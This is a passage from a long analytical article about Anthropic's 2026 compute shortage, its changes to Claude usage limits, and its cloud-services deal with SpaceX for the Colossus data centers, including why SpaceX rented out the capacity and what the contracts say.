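In February 2026, three months before the deal, Amodei explained on the Dwarkesh Podcast why he was not spending far more on data centers. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, had asked because Amodei expected AI to match "a country of geniuses" within a year or two.

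Amodei's main argument was that Anthropic has to choose its compute for 2027 long before it knows its 2027 revenue, because building or reserving a data center takes a year or two. In his example, revenue had grown tenfold each year and stood at about $10 billion on an annualized basis, so another two years at that pace would bring it to $1 trillion. If Anthropic trusted that trend and committed to $1 trillion a year of compute from the end of 2027, but revenue reached only $800 billion, he said no hedge could save the company. The same would happen if growth came a year late or slowed to fivefold a year.

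He argued that buying too much compute could bankrupt a company, while buying too little would only lose it some sales. He therefore accepted some risk of having more demand than Anthropic could serve. He added that the amount of compute Patel had in mind was not available to buy, and that extra research spending brings diminishing returns once a company spends tens of billions a year. He thought some rivals had not "written down the spreadsheet" and were spending because it sounded cool.

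When Amodei asked whether $1 trillion a year of compute would bring much more than $300 billion, Patel replied that it would if a competitor was buying that much. He also suggested that Anthropic could forecast a profit only because it was "systematically underinvesting in compute". Amodei denied this and said that demand was hard to predict.

He comes close to conceding the point in his own model of the business, though. In it, an AI company pays $100 billion a year for compute and uses half for research and half to serve customers, who pay it $150 billion, so it makes $50 billion. If demand is higher than the company expected, it moves chips from research to serving customers and profits rise. If demand is lower, research gets the spare chips and the company may lose money. An unusually high profit in this model is therefore a sign that the company bought too little compute.

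Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026, its only profitable quarter of the last seven, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). In the third quarter it had an operating loss of $567 million. The company attributed the loss to a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching donations and $5 billion of compute under short-term commitments, which "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year contracts. Without the donation charge it would have made a profit, but the high price of short-term compute is a real cost of having ordered too little earlier. The SpaceX rent may be a large part of that $5 billion, depending on how Anthropic classifies an agreement that runs for years but can end early.

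The May remark about planning for tenfold growth also does not quite fit with Amodei's statement to Patel in February that the compute Anthropic had bought "won't capture the full 10x a year". If that was right, Anthropic would have run short even if growth had only matched its top forecast. The surge made the shortage worse and brought it on sooner, but Anthropic had deliberately accepted some of the risk.

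Amodei's bankruptcy argument is convincing for purchases of $1 trillion a year, but weaker for the gap that opened in the spring. Anthropic spent about $3.4 billion on compute in the first quarter, going by the half-year and second-quarter figures, so 70% more would have cost about $2.4 billion, or almost $10 billion over a year. Anthropic could easily afford that by the summer of 2026, but it is less clear that it could have when it needed to place the order. It had raised about $141 billion by June, but only about $30 billion of that came before 2026. Its revenue growth had also slowed in late 2025 to fivefold a year, the pace Amodei said would ruin a company that had bet on tenfold. A larger order in 2025 would have been a serious risk, but it probably wouldn't have bankrupted Anthropic.

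Anthropic may not have been able to buy all the compute it wanted anyway. According to Parekh's description of a draft of its prospectus, Anthropic had sought more capacity than its big cloud partners would provide, and those partners increasingly saw it as a competitor. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Anthropic compute, own shares in it, buy its products and develop their own AI. In the filing, Anthropic warns that they could put their own needs first. This gave Anthropic a reason to look for other suppliers, even an unlikely one like Musk.

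By the autumn Anthropic was buying far more compute. Its amended filing lists about $895.4 billion of purchase commitments and leases, almost all for compute and infrastructure. Google's cloud accounts for $121.3 billion, and up to $120.5 billion could go to SpaceX. Totals in articles about the October version of the filing range from $542 billion to $800 billion, mainly because the articles count different sets of contracts. In *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, Tully (2026) found that about 70% of the value of seven contracts worth $630 billion was non-cancellable. In *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, Nolan (2026) suggests that the high price of short-term compute helps explain the rush to lock in capacity. Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the company will need still more, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

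Anthropic is now more exposed to the risk that Amodei described in February. MarketWatch reports that $69.8 billion of the commitments falls due by the end of September 2027 and $447.5 billion by the end of 2030. Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $67.8 billion, so revenue would have to grow slightly to cover the first year's payments alone, before staff and other expenses. Kahn reports that Anthropic's customers had committed to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases at the end of June.

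## What did Anthropic do with the capacity?

Anthropic used the SpaceX deal to loosen the limits on its customers. On 6 May, Anthropic announced three changes, "all effective today":

- It doubled the five-hour limit on Claude Code for the Pro, Max, Team and seat-based Enterprise plans.
- It ended the peak-hour reductions in Claude Code for Pro and Max accounts, which it had introduced in March.
- It raised the API limits for Opus, its high-end family of models, "considerably".

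A seat-based Enterprise plan charges a company a fixed price per user. According to 9to5Google's *Claude Code is getting higher usage limits, doubled for most users*, only the free plan got nothing. The March reductions had also applied to free users, and the announcement did not restore what they lost.

### The new API limits

An API limit caps how many tokens a customer can send to Claude (input) and get back (output) each minute. Anthropic sorts its API customers into tiers, and each tier has higher limits than the one below. The Decoder's *Anthropic taps SpaceX's Colossus-1 data center for 220,000 GPUs to power Claude* gives the old and new figures for Opus:

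| Tier | Input tokens per minute, before | After | Multiple | Output tokens per minute, before | After | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30,000 | 500,000 | 16.7 | 8,000 | 80,000 | 10 |
| 2 | 450,000 | 2,000,000 | 4.4 | 90,000 | 200,000 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 800,000 | 5,000,000 | 6.3 | 160,000 | 400,000 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 2,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 5 | 400,000 | 800,000 | 2 |

Tier 1 customers gained most. Their old limit of 30,000 tokens a minute was very low for a coding agent. In the hypothetical coding task described earlier, an agent without caching processes about 2.2 million tokens, nearly all input. That takes at least 73 minutes at the old limit, but can take less than five at the new limit of 500,000 tokens a minute.

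In every tier, Anthropic raised the input limit by a larger factor than the output limit. This suits coding agents, which read far more than they write. Reading also costs less than writing, so raising input limits is a cheaper way to give customers more. The increases probably cost Anthropic less than they appear to from the table, because most customers don't use their full limit every minute and API customers pay for each token they use.

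### Why a doubled five-hour limit does not double weekly use

Subscribers face both a session limit, which restrains short bursts of heavy use, and a weekly limit, which restrains people who use Claude heavily day after day. The session limit resets every five hours and the weekly limit once a week, according to Anthropic's help pages. The five-hour window opens with the user's first message, according to Vonk (2026) in *Claude Code weekly limits stay 50% higher, now through August 31*, while the weekly limit, which dates from August 2025, resets at a fixed time.

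On 6 May, Anthropic doubled only the five-hour limit. Suppose a plan allows 10 units of work per window and 80 per week (the numbers are invented):

- A programmer who works through one window each weekday, and always hits the limit, uses 50 units a week. With 20 units per window, five windows would come to 100, but the weekly limit stops the programmer at 80. That is a gain of 60%.
- A programmer who runs agents through several windows a day was already using all 80 units. The change adds nothing to the weekly total, which now just runs out sooner.
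- A programmer who never hit the five-hour limit gains nothing.

Appwrite, which makes tools for software developers, made the same point about heavy users in its advice to customers. It thought the change would help most with long agent runs, where someone gives Claude Code a feature to build and leaves it running for an hour.

Ending the peak-hour reductions probably put more strain on Anthropic's chips than the doubling did, because work that the March rules had pushed out of the busiest hours could now return. For a Pro or Max subscriber working on a weekday morning in New York, the two changes together more than doubled the session limit.

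### Higher limits before the chips arrived

Anthropic raised the limits on 6 May, but expected access to the Memphis chips only "within the month". The Decoder wrongly reports that the five-hour limits would double within a month. Anthropic's statement is clear about the date, and heise online's *Anthropic increases Claude usage for AI subscribers through SpaceX cooperation* also describes the upgrades as available immediately.

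Colossus 1 therefore probably wasn't handling the extra requests on the first day. Anthropic may have been willing to run its existing chips closer to their limit for a few weeks because it knew more were coming. It could also have borrowed chips from research, as Amodei's model of the business allows when demand is high. Neither company has said which Anthropic did.

Anthropic also credited its "other recent compute deals", but these can't explain much of the timing. Some of Amazon's capacity may have arrived by May, but the SpaceX deal was the only one on the list that promised a large amount of compute that month. Amodei presented the deal on stage as a way to raise limits for Pro and Max subscribers, according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic raises Claude Code usage limits, credits new deal with SpaceX* (2026). heise online writes more cautiously that the limits rose at the same time as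 the deal "and perhaps because of this".

The deal was probably the main reason Anthropic could raise limits in May instead of months later. Its effect on the size of the increase is much harder to judge. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to announce good news at a developer conference, where many attendees had complained about limits that spring.

### Inference in Memphis, and a hire from xAI

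Tom Brown, Anthropic's compute chief, wrote in May that the company would use the Colossus compute for inference, according to Business Insider's *Anthropic Is Paying SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month for AI Compute*. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to use SpaceX’s Colossus 1 supercomputer for inference* (2026) adds that the chips would process requests from Pro and Max users. Anthropic chose this use even though SpaceXAI advertised the data center for training and fine-tuning as well.

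It was a sensible choice for a cluster with mixed chips. Subscribers may also have been the easiest customers to serve from Memphis. Anthropic said in its announcement that enterprise customers in finance, healthcare and government increasingly need their data processed in a particular region, so one site in Tennessee can't serve all of them.

Serving subscribers from Colossus 1 in Memphis can also free Amazon and Google chips for training or for enterprise customers. Research could benefit greatly even if Anthropic trains no models there, but the company has not published figures that would show this.

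Anthropic also hired Ross Nordeen, an xAI co-founder who had worked on computing power there. On the day of the deal, Nordeen said he was joining Anthropic's compute team, the Miami Herald reported. He had spent years at Tesla before xAI and had left xAI about a month earlier, leaving Musk as its only remaining founder. CRN's *Anthropic’s 5 Huge Hires From OpenAI, Google, Microsoft And xAI In 2026* lists him as technical staff. It also lists Tim Hughes, a data center executive whom Anthropic hired in February to secure land, leases and power.

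Neither report connects Nordeen's job to Colossus 1, and he had left xAI before the companies announced the deal, so there is no good reason to treat his hiring as part of it. His experience would still be useful to a company moving into an xAI building.

### Limits from May to October

A week after the announcement, Anthropic raised the weekly limit as well, though only temporarily. From 13 May, the weekly allowance for Claude Code was 50% higher on the Pro, Max and Team plans and for older seat-based Enterprise users, according to Anthropic's *Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion*. Limits in the ordinary Claude chat apps did not change. The table shows how the Claude Code limits moved, with the level before 6 May set at 100:

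| From | Five-hour limit | Weekly limit |
|---|---|---|
| Before 6 May | 100, less at peak hours on Pro and Max | 100 |
| 6 May | 200 | 100 |
| 13 May | 200 | 150 |
| 14 September | 200 | 125 |
| 30 October | 200, or none for verified Ultra accounts | 125 |

The weekly increase did more for the heaviest users than anything Anthropic announced on 6 May. By 14 May, however, the company had tightened its rules for "harnesses", outside programs such as OpenClaw that run Claude as an agent. Harnesses can use far more compute than a person typing prompts, for the same flat fee. Under the new rules, subscribers would get a monthly credit to spend on them. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) reports that users called the changes "gaslighting" and claimed to be switching to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI offered new business customers two free months of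 Codex. Anthropic argued that its rules supported the way most people use Claude.

Anthropic repeatedly extended its promotion raising weekly usage limits, first to July, then to 19 August, and on 18 August to the end of the month. Vonk, a Claude Code user, counts the last of these as the fourth extension, and the first in which Anthropic said it hoped to make the higher limit permanent. In the same announcement, Anthropic warned that demand was strong enough to make capacity tight in the coming weeks. By then it should have had all of Colossus 1 for more than two months.

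Anthropic made only half of the increase permanent. In a post that Reece (2026) quotes, it said the 50% increase would stay in place until 14 September, when a permanent 25% increase would replace it. The fall from 150% to 125% of the original limits is a cut of 17%, as Anthropic acknowledged. Reece had to read the post several times before concluding that it was "actually bad news". *Anthropic raises Claude Code weekly limits by 25% for paid plans* (Saini, 2026) presents the same change as an increase. Both are right, since subscribers ended up with less than they had in August but more than in early May.

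The cut is the clearest sign that the shortage had returned or had never fully ended. Anthropic had wanted to keep the higher limit and had warned about capacity less than two weeks earlier. Its revenue was almost 50% higher in the third quarter than in the second, and a data center with a fixed number of chips can't keep up with that growth.

On 30 October, Anthropic renamed its two Max plans and removed the five-hour limit from the more expensive one. Max 5x, at $100 a month, became Max, and Max 20x, at $200, became Ultra. EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026) reports that prices and weekly allowances stayed the same. New Ultra accounts have a temporary limit until Anthropic verifies them, which it says is meant to prevent fraud and abuse.

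This looks more like competition than a sign of plentiful chips. 智东西's *Claude官宣取消5小时限额！ChatGPT负责人：最好宣布28天重置期* (2026) notes that OpenAI had doubled the allowances on several paid plans the day before. Anthropic also gave up fairly little. An Ultra subscriber can now use the week's allowance in one stretch, but the total hasn't increased, and Pro and Max subscribers still have the five-hour limit. 林's *Claude更名Ultra，已驗證帳號取消五小時額度限制* (2026) reports that Ultra also has a separate weekly cap on Fable, one of Anthropic's most powerful models.

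The old plan names had become a legal problem. *Anthropic must face Claude Max ad claims, report says* (Constantin, 2026), citing Courthouse News, reports that a US judge allowed key claims to proceed in a lawsuit over Anthropic's advertising of "5x or 20x more usage" for Max, and dismissed others. The judge did not decide whether the advertising misled anyone, but the figures that 林 takes from Anthropic's help pages show how it could have. Ultra allows 10 times as much weekly use as Pro. The weekly allowance did not change when the plan was renamed, so the plan called "20x" had offered only 10 times Pro's weekly use.

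### Customers still blocked in November

Many customers were still running into limits late in the year. Nick Patience, writing on Substack on 19 November, cites a survey by the research firm Futurum in which 62% of companies using Claude had had work slowed or blocked in the previous 30 days, compared with 37% for ChatGPT and 32% for Gemini. The survey counted rate limits, capacity caps and plan allowances together, so some of those companies may have bought too small a plan. Claude's customers may also run more coding agents than the others do. Even so, the wide gap suggests that the shortage did not end in May.

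There is less evidence on reliability. According to outages.live's *Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic reported degraded performance on Claude's website and developer console on 2 December, and some customers who had bought extra credits might have stayed blocked because of delays in applying them. The delays sound like a billing fault rather than a lack of chips, and a single incident can't show whether Claude has become more or less reliable since the spring.

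Anthropic was still struggling in October to get enough capacity from its big cloud partners, according to dpa-AFX's *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026), and some of its smaller suppliers were also in trouble. Patience reports that Anthropic may terminate a $34.9 billion contract with Lambda, which rents out AI chips, because Lambda missed a deadline for a lease. Another contract, worth up to $44.6 billion, with Nscale, a similar company, depends on financing that was not yet in place. SpaceX already had chips running, and Anthropic had by then agreed to rent much more capacity from it at Colossus 2.

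## Why did SpaceX rent out a data center built for Grok?

In May 2026 SpaceX had more chips than it could use well, and it was about to ask investors for around $75 billion. Most explanations start from one of these facts, but they disagree about why the chips were spare. Musk says Grok's training had moved to a newer site, analysts point to weak demand for Grok, and Bloomberg's sources describe technical trouble. Another suggested motive is that Musk wanted to strengthen a rival of OpenAI.

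### Training moved to Colossus 2

On the day of the announcement, Musk wrote on X that he was fine with leasing Colossus 1 because SpaceXAI "had already moved training to Colossus 2" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*). He compared the lease to SpaceX's launch business, which carries satellites for its competitors.

The S-1 supports him on the main point. In the passage Willison quoted, SpaceX wrote that Grok 5 "is currently being trained at COLOSSUS II".

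SpaceX probably decided recently to leave Colossus 1 out of Grok's training. At the end of March, five weeks before handing the site to Anthropic, SpaceX sent the SEC a confidential draft of its S-1, the *DRS*, which described Colossus 1 as "forming part of our coherent gigawatt-scale AI training cluster". "Coherent" here means that the chips work together as one machine. The other parts were a data center on Tulane Road in Memphis and one in Southaven, Mississippi, which SpaceX now calls Colossus 2. The amended filing of June kept the phrase for Colossus 2 and dropped it for Colossus 1, though lawyers may simply have updated the text after the deal.

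SpaceX's reported compute also grew from 0.7 gigawatts in the March draft to about 1.0 gigawatts in June, an increase roughly the size of Colossus 1. It could therefore rent out the whole older site and still have about as much compute as it had reported in March.

That sum leaves out Anthropic's share of Colossus 2. *Beyond rockets and satellites, SpaceX is quietly building an AI compute business* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the May agreement covered roughly 325,000 GPUs in all, which implies about 100,000 at Colossus 2. At around 2 kilowatts per Blackwell chip, those would draw another 0.2 gigawatts. SpaceX would have kept about half a gigawatt, which is more power than Colossus 1 ever had.

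In its S-1, SpaceX responded to the worry that the rental would hurt Grok by saying it had "sufficient capacity to provide compute for our own AI models" as well as for its customers, according to WIRED's *SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $15 Billion a Year*. It called this a "dual monetization strategy", meaning it could earn money from the same data centers through its own AI products and through rent. Half a gigawatt makes the response believable, but "sufficient" is vague, since a company trying to build the best model can nearly always use more chips.

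Musk's account explains why Grok's main training run no longer needed Colossus 1, but not why SpaceX had no other use for the building. SpaceX could have run smaller experiments there or used the chips to answer Grok's users. The night before the announcement, xAI told developers that it would shut down eight models on 15 May, including Grok 4.1 Fast, which it had released only in November. Willison wondered whether those models had been running at Colossus 1. If so, xAI may have been shutting them down to make room for Anthropic. But Willison had no evidence for this, and Musk had said in 2025 that outside cloud companies handled Grok's inference.

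### Demand for Grok

Chkaiban, the New Street analyst, told Roytburg that Grok earned less than $1 billion a year, while Anthropic was on course for more than $40 billion. Roytburg concludes that Musk had more compute than Grok could use.

Grok was still gaining users, though. By SpaceX's count, 117 million people used its AI features in the month to 31 March 2026, up almost a third from 89 million three months earlier. The figure includes anyone who used Grok at least once in 30 days, so someone who asked it a single question on X counts the same as a programmer who used it all day.

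The extra users don't seem to have brought in much extra money. SpaceX's AI segment, which includes X as well as Grok, had revenue of $818 million in the first quarter, compared with an average of $800 million a quarter in 2025. Weaker advertising on X could hide some growth in Grok's sales, since the first quarter is usually slow for advertising. Even so, a business of this size would not need 230,000 chips to serve its customers.

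Weak demand is a less convincing explanation for why the *training* chips were free, because a developer can keep a training cluster busy however few customers it has. But low sales meant that SpaceX had no large inference business to move into Colossus 1 after training moved out, and that it had to pay for any chips it kept for research out of other income. In the S-1, SpaceX described the Anthropic deal as a way to "monetize unused compute capacity", according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*.

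### Busy chips and efficient chips

The most quoted evidence that xAI had chips to spare is an 11% figure from an internal memo, which The Information described in *XAI Shows How Hard It Is to Use a Lot of GPUs at Once*. The figure is easy to misread. Wccftech's headline, *xAI Is Reportedly Using Just 11% of Its 550,000 NVIDIA GPUs*, makes it sound as if almost 90% of the chips were switched off.

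The memo actually gave xAI's model FLOPs utilization, or MFU. FLOPs are floating-point operations, the kind of arithmetic an AI model needs. The measure is:

MFU = calculations the model needed ÷ calculations the chips could have done at top speed

For example, an H100 can do roughly 1,000 trillion calculations a second in a number format common in training. Training a model with 100 billion adjustable numbers takes about 600 billion calculations for each token of text. At top speed, each chip would add about 1,670 tokens a second to the training run. At an MFU of 40% it would add about 670, and at 11% about 180.

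A chip that manages 180 tokens a second may still be running a job every second of the day. It spends most of that time waiting for data from its own memory or for results from other chips. An average of 11% across the company could therefore describe quite different situations:

- Every chip works around the clock, but at 11% of its top speed.
- The chips run at 40% of top speed, but only for a little over a quarter of the time, and sit idle while researchers study the results.
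- A few well-run clusters do most of the work, and older ones do very little.

Wccftech mentions both idle time and bottlenecks in xAI's software, so both probably contributed. Nobody reaches 100%. A researcher at a rival company told The Information that most of xAI's competitors struggled to pass 40%, but called 11% "appallingly low". Wccftech gives 43% to 46% for Meta and Google, and reports that xAI was aiming for 50% but doesn't say by when.

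The Information's 11% figure covers all of xAI's roughly 500,000 GPUs, more than half of them outside Colossus 1, so it can't show that Colossus 1 was worse than the other sites. But Tom's Hardware blames the 11% on the mix of chips at Colossus 1.

A low MFU doesn't prove that a company has too many chips, either, since a company that wastes most of its computing power needs more chips to finish the same work. But it does suggest a cheaper way to get more done, which is to improve the software. Better software could have made up for the loss of Colossus 1. If all the chips are treated as equal, 500,000 of them at an MFU of 11% do as much as 55,000 at top speed. Without the 230,000 at Colossus 1, the other 270,000 would have to reach about 20% to do the same amount of training. That is half of what rivals manage, and the chips at Colossus 2 are also faster.

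### Bloomberg's report of technical trouble

On 12 June, the day SpaceX went public, Bloomberg reported that the company had rented out Colossus 1 after its own teams had trouble using it. *SpaceX“出租算力之谜”有了解释* gives a detailed account. According to people familiar with the matter, SpaceX had planned to train its most advanced models on a single cluster spanning three data center campuses. Colossus 1 was more than 10 miles from the other two, and an aging network worsened the delays in the connection. Colossus 1 also had a mix of chips, while the newer sites had mostly Blackwells. SpaceX decided that renting it out made more sense than spending more to fix it.

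Bloomberg's sources were anonymous, and SpaceX did not respond to its request for comment. But SpaceX described the same three-site training cluster in the March draft of its S-1, which supports an important part of the story. By June it had removed Colossus 1 from the description, as one would expect if the plan had failed.

xAI trained Grok at Colossus 1 for well over a year, when the site operated on its own. The reported trouble came from joining it to the other sites. Once SpaceX gave up on that, Colossus 1 was surplus capacity, at least for the largest training runs. Musk has also said that SpaceX might have to take the site back if compute became extremely tight, which suggests the chips are still useful for Grok. Constantin therefore goes too far in writing that SpaceX rented out the site "not because it had surplus capacity" but because it couldn't make the site work for its own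 models.

SpaceX's newer buildings also had technical problems, but the company kept using them for Grok. In the March draft, SpaceX said it had built the first two clusters on Tulane Road for $2.7 million per megawatt, compared with an industry benchmark of $12.3 million. By June it had replaced those figures with a general statement that its costs were "considerably lower" than the benchmarks. Wayt and Pau report in *xAI’s Fast, Cheap Data Center Build-Out Has Hidden Costs* that the fast, low-cost construction came with trade-offs, including poor reliability.

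### How a slow link holds up a training run

Latency is the delay between sending data and receiving it. It matters in training because the chips have to agree with one another again and again. In the simplest arrangement for several sites, each has a complete copy of the model, and every training step goes like this:

1. Each site takes a different batch of text and runs it through its copy of the model.
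2. Its chips work out how to adjust the model's numbers so that it would predict that text better.
3. The sites send each other these adjustments and average them.
4. Every site applies the average, so that all the copies match again, and the next step begins.

No site can start the next step until it has the adjustments from all the others. A large run repeats this cycle many thousands of times, so even a short wait in each step adds up to days or weeks.

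Suppose, for illustration, that the model has 1 trillion adjustable numbers and each adjustment takes up two bytes, so a site has to send 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, in every step. If each step's calculations take 5 seconds and the link carries 10 trillion bits a second, sending takes 1.6 seconds and the chips are idle for about a quarter of the run. With an older link that has a fifth of that capacity, sending takes 8 seconds and the chips are idle for more than half of the run.

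The distance alone is a much smaller problem. Light takes about 80 microseconds to travel 10 miles through optical fiber, and a single delay of that length makes no difference in a 5-second step. The delay starts to matter if engineers split the model itself between sites, because chips then have to exchange results in the middle of the calculation. Making 10,000 exchanges one after another would add 0.8 seconds to each step.

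Ten miles was therefore not an impossible distance. The "latency" in the reports probably also includes limited capacity and slow equipment along the route, and 卜 mentions insufficient bandwidth between sites as one cause of slowdowns in this kind of cluster. Engineers can reduce the waiting by sending the first adjustments while the chips are still calculating the rest, by synchronizing less often, or by installing faster links. These fixes take time and skilled people, and at an MFU of 11%, xAI's engineers had plenty to fix inside the data centers before they improved the connections between them.

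In a combined cluster, the straggler effect would also have slowed Colossus 2, because its Blackwells would have had to wait for the H100s across town. Leaving Colossus 1 out could have made the remaining chips more productive.

Technical trouble can't be the whole explanation, because SpaceX also rented out newer chips. Anthropic's agreement included part of Colossus 2 from the start, and Wccftech's *SpaceX Rented Out Colossus 1 Over Its Mish Mash of GPUs* points out that a later customer got GB300s there, an even newer type of Blackwell chip. SpaceX could have used those chips for Grok without the problems Bloomberg described.

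### Losses before the share sale

SpaceX was spending very heavily on AI when it made the deal. The amended S-1 gives these figures for the AI segment, and the last column multiplies the quarter by four:

| | 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Quarter, annualized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.2 billion | $0.8 billion | $3.3 billion |
| Operating loss | $6.4 billion | $2.5 billion | $9.9 billion |
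| Capital spending | $12.7 billion | $7.7 billion | $30.9 billion |

AI accounted for about three-quarters of SpaceX's capital spending in the first quarter, more than three times as much as rockets and Starlink together. The AI business lost $2.47 billion that quarter, and the $1.2 billion operating profit from the segment that includes Starlink covered less than half of that. The AI loss was slightly smaller than SpaceX's operating loss for all of 2025, which was $2.59 billion, although The Deep Dive writes that it was larger.

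The operating loss and the capital spending should not be added together, because both include the price of chips. SpaceX counts the full price as capital spending when it buys a chip, then records it gradually in the operating loss as the chip loses value, whether or not anyone uses the chip. Roytburg points out that the data center was already built and that its only significant running cost was electricity, plus a small amount for staff. Almost any rent above the electricity bill would therefore be better for SpaceX than leaving the chips idle.

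The agreed rent of $1.25 billion a month comes to $3.75 billion a quarter, which is more than the AI operating loss at the start of the year. It covers only about half of the capital spending, so SpaceX still needed a lot of outside money to keep building.

Before SpaceX's S-1 revealed the rent, Mirae Asset Securities had estimated it at $5 billion to $6 billion a year and thought this would bring xAI close to breaking even, Tom's Hardware reported. Both the rent and xAI's loss turned out to be far higher, though the rent also covered part of Colossus 2. Mirae Asset also had an interest in the subject, since the cover of the S-1 lists it among the banks selling the shares.

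The analysts Roytburg interviewed thought SpaceX made the deal because of its coming share sale. SpaceX wanted a valuation of $1.75 trillion to $2 trillion, and investors pay more for each dollar of profit at a cloud company than at an aerospace company. Roytburg reports that Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon traded at about twice as high a multiple of expected earnings as Boeing and Lockheed Martin. At those multiples, $10 billion of profit might be worth $150 billion at an aerospace company and $300 billion at a cloud company. IDC's *Anthropic, SpaceXAI, and the New Compute Race in AI* (2026) similarly argues that Colossus could earn SpaceX a higher valuation than rockets and Starlink alone.

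Andrew Moore, who used to run Google's cloud AI business, was more doubtful. He told Roytburg that large customers choose data centers mainly by location and want backups in case one fails, which a single huge site in Memphis can't offer. But Anthropic's contract gave SpaceX a famous customer to show investors, even though SpaceX was still far from rivaling Amazon as a cloud provider.

SpaceX's sales pitch changed quickly between drafts of the filing. In March it listed six growth strategies for AI, including designing its own chips and putting data centers in orbit. Renting compute to other AI companies was not among them, but SpaceX did count AI infrastructure as a $2.4 trillion market, so the idea wasn't completely new. By 20 May it had signed a deal with Anthropic and told investors it expected "additional similar services contracts".

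The timing suggests that the share sale made SpaceX hurry, but it doesn't mean that SpaceX made the deal only to impress investors. SpaceX kept renting out compute after the listing, and Musk seems to have become more convinced of the idea. Udinmwen reports that in November Musk warned engineers that "wasting GPUs" was a firing offense, when Anthropic and Google were paying billions for the same capacity. SpaceX had also sidelined work on Grok Imagine, its image and video generator. By then Musk was treating Grok's use of chips as lost rental income.

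### A favor to OpenAI's rival?

Musk had a reason to enjoy helping Anthropic. When SpaceX and Anthropic announced the deal, he was suing OpenAI's leadership in federal court, and Anthropic was the competitor most likely to take OpenAI's business customers. More compute made Claude Code a stronger competitor to OpenAI's Codex.

That evidence is circumstantial, and the terms of the deal add little to it. SpaceX charged Anthropic about $15 billion a year, and according to the S-1, either side could leave with 90 days' notice. Someone who mainly wanted to hurt OpenAI might have offered a lower price or a firm long-term commitment. Helping Claude also hurts Grok, because the two compete for the same programmers.

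SpaceX's later deal with Google is consistent with both the rivalry theory and a willingness to rent to anyone, because Google also competes with OpenAI. Musk's comparison with satellite launches is a better argument against the theory, since SpaceX carries satellites for its direct competitors. But he also said that compute customers must take the right steps to make their AI good for humanity, and he could use that condition to turn OpenAI away. Renting to OpenAI on similar terms would be strong evidence against the theory. Without such evidence, the rivalry is best seen as something that made the deal more attractive to Musk, though SpaceX had good financial reasons to sign it anyway.

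### Which explanations fit together?

Musk's account and Bloomberg's are mostly compatible. Musk said that training had moved, and Bloomberg's sources explained why the new arrangement left out Colossus 1. The accounts differ mainly in tone. Musk made the move sound like a routine upgrade, while the sources described a failed plan. SpaceX had good reason to prefer Musk's version while it was promoting its data centers to investors.

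Weak demand for Grok probably mattered more than the network. If Grok had been growing like Claude, SpaceX could have run it at Colossus 1 for paying users, as Anthropic does with Claude, and the slow links and mixed chips would hardly have mattered. Without more sales, SpaceX would still have had a $2.5 billion quarterly loss and a customer willing to pay more than that in rent, even if the network had been perfect. The slow links and mixed chips help explain why SpaceX was willing to rent out all of Colossus 1 but only some of Colossus 2.

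SpaceX was still trying to build a leading model. It was training Grok 5 at the time, and Bret Johnsen, its finance chief, said that the company was not abandoning its own AI services. But Mollick's argument that a company still in the race would keep its chips is partly convincing, especially for the newer chips at Colossus 2. SpaceX was no longer willing to reserve all its best hardware for its own models.

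## What do the contracts say, and how have they changed?

Anthropic could pay SpaceX as much as $120.5 billion under the current agreements, but either company can leave in the first half of 2027, long before the payments reach that sum. SpaceX has not published the contracts. Outsiders know the terms from summaries that both companies wrote for investors:

| Document | Full monthly fee | Possible total | First chance to give notice | Earliest exit |
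|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX's S-1, 20 May | $1.25 billion | About $45 billion | At once | August 2026 |
| SpaceX's amended S-1, 1 June | $1.25 billion | About $45 billion | August 2026 | Around 1 November 2026 |
| Anthropic's S-1, 26 October | About $3.1 billion | Up to $120.5 billion | January and March 2027 | April to June 2027 |

### The terms in May

Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a lower fee in May and June 2026 while SpaceX brought the capacity online, according to the S-1 passage that Willison quoted. Either side could end the "Cloud Services Agreements" with 90 days' notice. The Deep Dive reported that an Anthropic spokesperson confirmed the monthly price to Business Insider.

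SpaceX did not disclose the lower fee for May and June 2026, so the total is uncertain by up to $2.5 billion. The 35 months from July 2026 through May 2029 cost $43.75 billion at the full rate. Adding May and June 2026 at that rate would bring the total to $46.25 billion for 37 months. Bloomberg wrote "nearly $45 billion", which is about the cost of 36 months at the full rate.

It isn't clear when Colossus 2 became part of the deal. Anthropic announced only Colossus 1 on 6 May. Verdict's *Anthropic secures SpaceX deal* describes the second site as a later expansion, which Tom Brown, Anthropic's compute chief, outlined in a post. SpaceX's S-1 filing dates the agreements only to "May 2026". Anthropic may have added Colossus 2 in the two weeks before the filing, or the companies may have agreed on both sites at the start and announced only one.

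### A cloud service rather than a lease

Musk and much of the press call the deal a lease. In a lease, the owner hands over a particular thing, such as an apartment or an aircraft, and the tenant controls its use until the term ends. Under US accounting rules, too, a contract contains a lease only if the customer controls an identified asset. A contract usually doesn't meet that test if the supplier can swap in a different asset whenever it suits the supplier.

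In a cloud services agreement, the customer buys a quantity of computing. The supplier keeps, runs and repairs the machines, and the customer's engineers use them over a network. SpaceX wrote in its amended S-1 that it owns and operates the Colossus clusters. Anthropic can use the GPUs and the ordinary processors, storage and networking around them, and it keeps the rights to its models and data.

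This puts most of the long-term risk on SpaceX. If Anthropic leaves, it takes its data with it and has no building to sell. SpaceX would have to find another use for the chips, which lose value as Nvidia releases better ones.

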